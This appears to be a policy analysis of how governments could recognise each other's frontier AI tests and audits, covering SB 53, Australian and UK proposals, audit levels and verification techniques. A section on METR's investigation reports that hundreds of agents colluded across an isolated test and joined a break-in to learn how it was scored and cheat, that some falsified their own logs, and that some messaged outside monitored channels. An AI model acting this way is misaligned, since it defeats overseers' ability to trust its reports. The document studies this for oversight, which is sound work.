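The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It writes banking standards, including standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. A standard binds a bank only after the bank's own country has written it into law. The United States has been a member since the committee began in 1974, and American authorities still decide which of its standards apply to American banks.

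Governments use this freedom. The committee wanted its members to apply the final part of Basel III, its current standards, by January 2023, but the EU started two years late. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's version of earlier rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. They could publish the grade but not impose a penalty.

Common rules also did not always produce the same numbers. In a study published in 2013, the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans using their own internal models. It calculated that, for a bank whose capital was 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the differences could have moved that ratio as low as 8% or as high as 12% in the most extreme cases.

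National institutes could run a similar exercise for AI. They could give several developers and evaluators the same open-weight model and written standard, ask each for a verdict, and publish how much the verdicts differ. If they differ widely, countries would have good reason not to accept each other's results yet, and the differences would show which parts of the standard need tighter wording.

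Bank supervisors have decades of records on how often borrowers default, and they measure losses in money. AI evaluators have few incidents to learn from and no common unit of harm. A Basel-style committee for AI could therefore agree on what to measure long before it could agree on a numerical standard.

Some AI rules are already becoming more alike without a committee. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, California's Senate Bill 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Similar laws make recognition easier, but New York's officials do not have to accept a document merely because California's would.

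### Equivalence, and what Senate Bill 53 allows

A declaration of equivalence is usually unilateral, and the country that makes it can withdraw it. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a broader treaty, although Switzerland had not weakened its rules for exchanges. A developer that relied on such a declaration for AI could lose access to a market for reasons unrelated to its models.

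California has a limited form of equivalence. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's requirements. A developer can then meet its state reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal text and doing so. If the developer breaches that text, it violates the California law, even if the text is only guidance. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

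The substitution covers only incident reports. A developer must still publish its safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, however strict the federal rules become. The provision does not mention foreign rules, so a report to the EU AI Office cannot replace one to California. Congress has not passed a law on frontier incidents, which leaves little for California to designate as a substitute.

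Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) compares the three state laws. New York's provision is as narrow as California's. Illinois would also let qualifying federal rules satisfy its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits. In each state, officials decide which federal rules qualify. The firm thinks these provisions may also protect the state laws in court by making a conflict with future federal law less likely. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, according to Tam.

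Definitions could make even this limited equivalence difficult. Under Senate Bill 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, injured nobody. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A federal rule that matched California's could therefore exclude it too.

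### How California uses outside standards

California's law also refers to outside standards but does not require any of them. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could probably comply by explaining that it had found no suitable standard.

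California's law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework committed it to an ISO standard on model testing, California could penalise the company for ignoring that standard, even though ISO cannot. The risk of penalties gives developers a reason to make vague promises. The company could later drop the commitment, provided it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

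International standards could also affect who has to comply. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must take account of thresholds in international standards. But if a federal law or regulation has a definition, the department must follow it as far as the purposes of the state law allow. The legislature then decides whether to act on the recommendation.

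This light approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". The report also cited the value of "aligning standards across jurisdictions to reduce compliance burdens on developers", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Singer and colleagues write that the state's law puts the idea into practice by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The researchers think this will produce the evidence that later policies need, in California and abroad. Some of these researchers have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services.

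Other governments need no agreement with California to use the company frameworks and summaries of test results that it makes public. But a summary is a weak basis for recognition, since it may leave out the number of attempts, and the law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

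On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that California set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such testing could draw on two laws Newsom had already signed. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI risks, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The recommendations would also extend disclosure to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

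None of the recommendations is law yet. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. If California makes testing compulsory, it will have to decide whether to accept tests by CAISI or by a British or European body.

### Australia's plan and the question of whose test counts

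Australia faces the same decision with less influence over the companies. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a new regulator to enforce mandatory rules on frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: keep security controls in place during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards.

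The Australian government has not settled which companies or models the rules would cover, what an independent evaluation must include, what counts as "rapidly", or how large the penalties would be. It has given no start date, but the bill is expected to reach parliament in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials said Australia's own AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. A parliamentary committee has since said it wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI laboratories, but it thinks companies training models overseas could meet the same requirements through the network of national institutes. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee also recommends following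 international standards "where appropriate".

The two ideas are compatible if the Australian institute may accept a partner's test report and then make its own assessment. That would be a sensible use of a small staff and would keep the decision in Australia. It would also give the network a legal role it has never had. Parliament would need to specify what a report must contain and what happens if a partner cannot share one. The committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can limit access to foreign models, even those from close allies.

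Australia has good reason not to rely on another country for incident reports. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the June break-in to the Medicare statistics service until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. If Australia accepted a report to an American agency instead, it would have to trust that agency to pass on the news. Notifying Australia directly costs a company very little, whereas repeating a long evaluation can be expensive, so relying on another country is much more useful for tests than for incident reports.

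### One model, tested once, in three markets

Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 computing operations. CAISI tests the model once before release for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, and gives the company a full report, which the company may share. The company has signed the EU's code of practice, and in December 2026 it offers the model in the EU, California and Australia.

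| Authority | What it could accept today | What it would still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The cyber and biological results, as evidence in the developer's own safety report | Assessments of loss of control and harmful manipulation, and any settings or logs missing from CAISI's report |
| California | A published summary that mentions CAISI's test as third-party involvement | The developer's framework, summaries of its own risk assessments, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
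| Australia | The whole report, as voluntary information | Nothing by law yet; under the government's plan, an independent evaluation |

The EU AI Office can use the American results but cannot treat them as a certificate. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, may need a certificate from an outside body, and a foreign body can issue it if its country has an agreement with the EU. The Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models, and only a European harmonised standard can create the presumption of conformity. The code requires external evaluators to be qualified and independent, but they need not be European. If CAISI had made only a light attempt to elicit the model's capabilities, or had tested an earlier version, the developer would have to repeat the cyber and biological tests too.

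In California, the developer decides which assessments its framework requires, and no official decides before release whether the testing was good enough. The developer is liable if it skips those assessments or makes a materially false or misleading statement about the risk. CAISI's test would therefore save the company work only where the framework allowed an outside test to replace its own. Otherwise, a company that had promised to test for loss of control would still have to do so.

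Australia's institute could ask to test the model itself, but the company could refuse. Once a law is in force, Australia could accept CAISI's report for cyberattacks and biological weapons if parliament adopts the committee's proposal to use the network. The Australian institute would then have to arrange tests only for the remaining serious risks.

All of this assumes that the developer is allowed to share the report. If the National Security Agency had instead tested the model with its classified cyber benchmark, the developer could probably tell the other authorities little more than that a test had taken place. Those authorities would then have to test the model from scratch, however good the American test was.

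Suppose the developer trains the model further two months later and gives it new tools. CAISI's results describe the old version, which may be less capable. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer sets its own criteria for when a change is large enough. The EU or Australia could apply a stricter threshold and ask for new results when the developer's criteria required none. Any agreement to recognise test reports would therefore need a common rule for when a report expires, such as after a set increase in training compute or when the model gains any new tool that lets it act on outside systems.

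## How outsiders could check that a standard was met

A European or Australian regulator that relies on an American test report has to trust that the report is accurate and that the model has not changed since it was tested. A developer that announces its model meets a standard is making five claims, and good evidence for one may be useless for another.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who could see the evidence |
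|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test as described | Full logs and settings, and a repeat of some runs by someone else | An evaluator with access to the logs and the model |
| The model tested is the model in use | A match between the two, including the filters and tools around the model | An evaluator inside the company; in part, anyone who can query the product |
| The safeguards work | Determined attacks on the product that fail | Skilled testers with permission to attack it |
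| The developer left out nothing relevant | A full list of models, tests and incidents that agrees with independent records | An evaluator who is free to choose what to examine |
| The checks cover models used only inside the company | Records of which models exist, what they can reach and how much computing power they use | Staff, and outsiders whom the company or the law lets in |

An evaluator can check the first claim with little work by repeating a random sample of runs. If a developer had invented a tenth of its results, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one invented result (1 − 0.9^30). Recognising it would be harder. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the evaluator would have to run each sampled task several times.

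The tested model sometimes differs from the product on purpose. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments and that developers sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards. Testing these versions is the right way to measure a dangerous ability, but someone then has to test the product separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the product also changes whenever the company adds a tool or relaxes a filter.

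Nobody can permanently settle the claim about safeguards. British and American testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026, and Amazon researchers still found a jailbreak. A useful report would therefore give the date of the testers' attacks and the effort they put in.

Omissions are even harder to rule out, because no single document can prove that nothing is missing. An evaluator can look for them by comparing records that different people keep for different reasons, such as the safety team's list of models and the data centre's record of computing use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count a refusal of access against a company unless the company has a good reason for it.

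### What METR found inside OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the best public example of what outside access can establish. Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

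The team found that about 1,200 agents had communicated during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check limited to products would have missed nearly all of them.

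The researchers at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test how complete the set was, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages on the main channel, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The method could not detect messages sent elsewhere, and METR found that agents had sent some.

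This is a good model for checking omissions, because the investigators chose the sample. The investigation also exposed a weakness in the evidence for the first claim, since agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. A standard should therefore require developers to keep test logs where the model cannot alter them.

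The transcripts were too long for METR's team of three to read, so the team relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had misled it. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because there was so much material to analyse.

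OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The team could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. It also could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR reports that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. But METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

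The investigation therefore provides strong evidence of what the agents did, but only weak evidence about whether it could happen again. METR has called for investigators to also examine the causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Examining the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

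A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence after a plane crash. Manufacturers supply experts to help, but the board decides what to publish.

### Four levels of audit

METR's visit was a one-off, on terms OpenAI had agreed to. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which more than 40 researchers published in January 2026, proposes regular audits of whole companies, covering their models, computing hardware and management. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditor's conclusion is more reliable, even if that conclusion is that the company is unsafe.

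| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal data; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
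| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, its training data and relevant internal messages; constant monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

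At AAL-1 the auditor tests one system and takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. At AAL-3 the auditor may examine anything, so models used only inside the company are fully covered. AAL-4 is for those who suspect that the company or its government is cheating. The researchers think an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

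Audits at AAL-1 were already possible in January. The researchers count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but were very uncertain. These later dates look optimistic. In August METR had access to raw transcripts and nine OpenAI researchers, more than AAL-1 usually offers, but it could not choose its own questions, and that freedom is central to AAL-3.

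Audit results would also expire. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, look again after events such as a major training run or an incident, and use software to watch for daily changes. A certificate would list the model version and safeguards it depended on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if either changed. Countries that recognise each other's test reports could adopt the same rule.

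Auditors' independence is harder to arrange. The researchers want lead auditors to own no shares in the company, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and disclose financial ties. They also say that payment must not depend on the result. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a warning sign. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a specialist firm that audited all of them equally would get about 20% of its fees from each. The researchers accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

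Getting only a small percentage of its revenue from a client does not guarantee that an auditor will be reliable either. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still approved misleading accounts. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture would also pass a percentage test, because Accenture is so large. It would fail the stricter AAL-3 rule, which requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

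After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The researchers want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They prefer private auditors to government ones because they doubt that agencies can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Some of them work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. CAISI's small budget supports their doubt about capacity, but UK AISI's record suggests that a government can build a capable team with enough funding.

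### Checking a model without receiving its weights

Developers are unlikely to send their model weights to a foreign regulator, and a careful regulator would not want to guard them. Several techniques could let the regulator check developers' claims without receiving the weights.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. CAISI could print the hash of the model it tested in its report. An inspector at a data centre in Europe could then have a server calculate the hash of the model it was running and compare it with the one in the report.

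Hashes work today and cost almost nothing, but customers need an inspector to use them because they never see the weights. The inspector must check that the server is hashing the model it actually runs. A harmless change, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, also makes the hashes differ. Filters, tools and standing instructions would need separate hashes.

Someone who can only send questions can compare the product's answers with the tested model's. Suppose the tested model completes a certain sentence with the word "blue" half the time, and the product does so 60% of the time. About 390 queries to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In 2024, Stanford researchers used a more refined comparison on 31 commercial services running Meta's open models, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of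 the original weights.

This method can catch honest mistakes today, but a dishonest company could recognise the auditor's queries and send them to the approved model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Auditors can reduce this risk by sending queries from ordinary customer accounts.

Secure hardware offers stronger proof. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 AI chip, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read. The checking process, called attestation, has three steps:

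1. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, adding a random number from the regulator so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one it expects.

The same protection could solve the problem of secret test questions by letting an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the questions or seeing the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this on H100 chips with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

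Attestation is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers in the United States showed that an attacker could attach equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and use them to undermine the protection of Nvidia's chips. A developer that owns its data centre has that access. Attestation is therefore useful between parties that broadly trust each other, but it is not yet good enough for rivals. At AAL-4, auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering.

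Records of computing use address the last two claims in the table. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 69 million, including idle time, the auditor has to explain the other 3 million. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for

3,000,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 operations,

or a little under half the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The records could therefore rule out a large secret training run that month. They would be much less help in finding a small one, and retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

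The auditor also has to know that the records are true, since a company could label training as customer service. Researchers are working on "proof of training", in which a developer saves hashed snapshots of a model as it learns. The auditor picks random intervals between snapshots, repeats the training in each and checks that the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But slight differences in how chips round numbers can make the results differ even when the developer is honest, and nobody has made the method routine for frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that reliable computing records are technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels would take such claims largely on trust.

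### What each arrangement would let outsiders check

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can examine | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing at home | CAISI and security agencies | Models that developers agree to share before release | Occasional findings |
| Anthropic's proposal | Evaluators inside the company, and a federal agency | Training, internal use and released models | The evaluators' reviews, with some redactions |
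| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI, and an independent auditor every year | Models before release, and the company's safety practices | CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
| Google DeepMind's proposal | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Models before release, partly with secret questions | Hassabis does not specify |
| National institutes | Government testers | Open-weight models, and others that developers agree to share | Methods and some joint findings |
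| EU code of practice | External evaluators and the AI Office | The developer's safety report, and the model if the office decides to test it | Little, since the full report goes to the office |
| UN and G20 plans | Experts whom nobody has yet chosen | Whatever a future agreement allows | Under the Paris Call, non-sensitive findings |

Most of these arrangements focus on a model shortly before its release. That is a good time to check the test and the safeguards, but the next update can make the results out of date. Evaluators who stay inside a company could check all five claims, provided they choose what to examine.

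Outsiders have the least information in the United States, where the cyber assessment is classified and only participating companies will see the details of the government's review process, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. One of the policy projects in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the partners that get early access.

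### British MPs ask for legal powers

On 18 November 2026 the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary access to models was not enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models, the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and weak controls on training and internal use. Because UK AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, developers also don't have to tell it about incidents, or act if it thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

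Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies use different thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. These pressures matter for verification because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has left something out.

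The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a system would require a new assessment. The regulator could pause dangerous training or testing, block a release or suspend a service. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. Separating the two bodies makes sense because developers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them.

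Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An auditor who works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another, and a published safety test may help attackers. Companies already manage similar problems during mergers by letting a separate team study confidential records in a controlled setting. Outside evaluators can still get extensive access, as METR did when OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Some redaction is justified, but a regulator or other neutral party should have the final decision on what to redact, because a developer can easily mistake embarrassing information for a trade secret.

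Security is a better reason to limit access, because a stolen model could be used without any of its safeguards, and each additional person who can copy the weights raises the risk of theft. However, most of the evidence in the first table is logs, records and answers, which evaluators can study on the company's premises and equipment. They need the weights mainly to study closely how a model works, and a law could reserve that access for the highest levels of audit.

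The estimated fees are small for a leading developer. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million AAL-2 audit. The fees weigh more heavily on small companies, which is a good reason for public funding, or for lighter checks where their models pose less risk. Audits also take up safety staff's time, which may be scarcer than money after an incident.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that companies outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Even with a new law, a British inspector would need the consent of the company, and possibly of its government, to enter a laboratory in California.

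The MPs therefore want ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, including cooperation on access to models. Andy Burnham has already offered UK AISI's expertise to developers and other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The committee says international talks must not delay a UK law, but the government intends to seek international agreement first.
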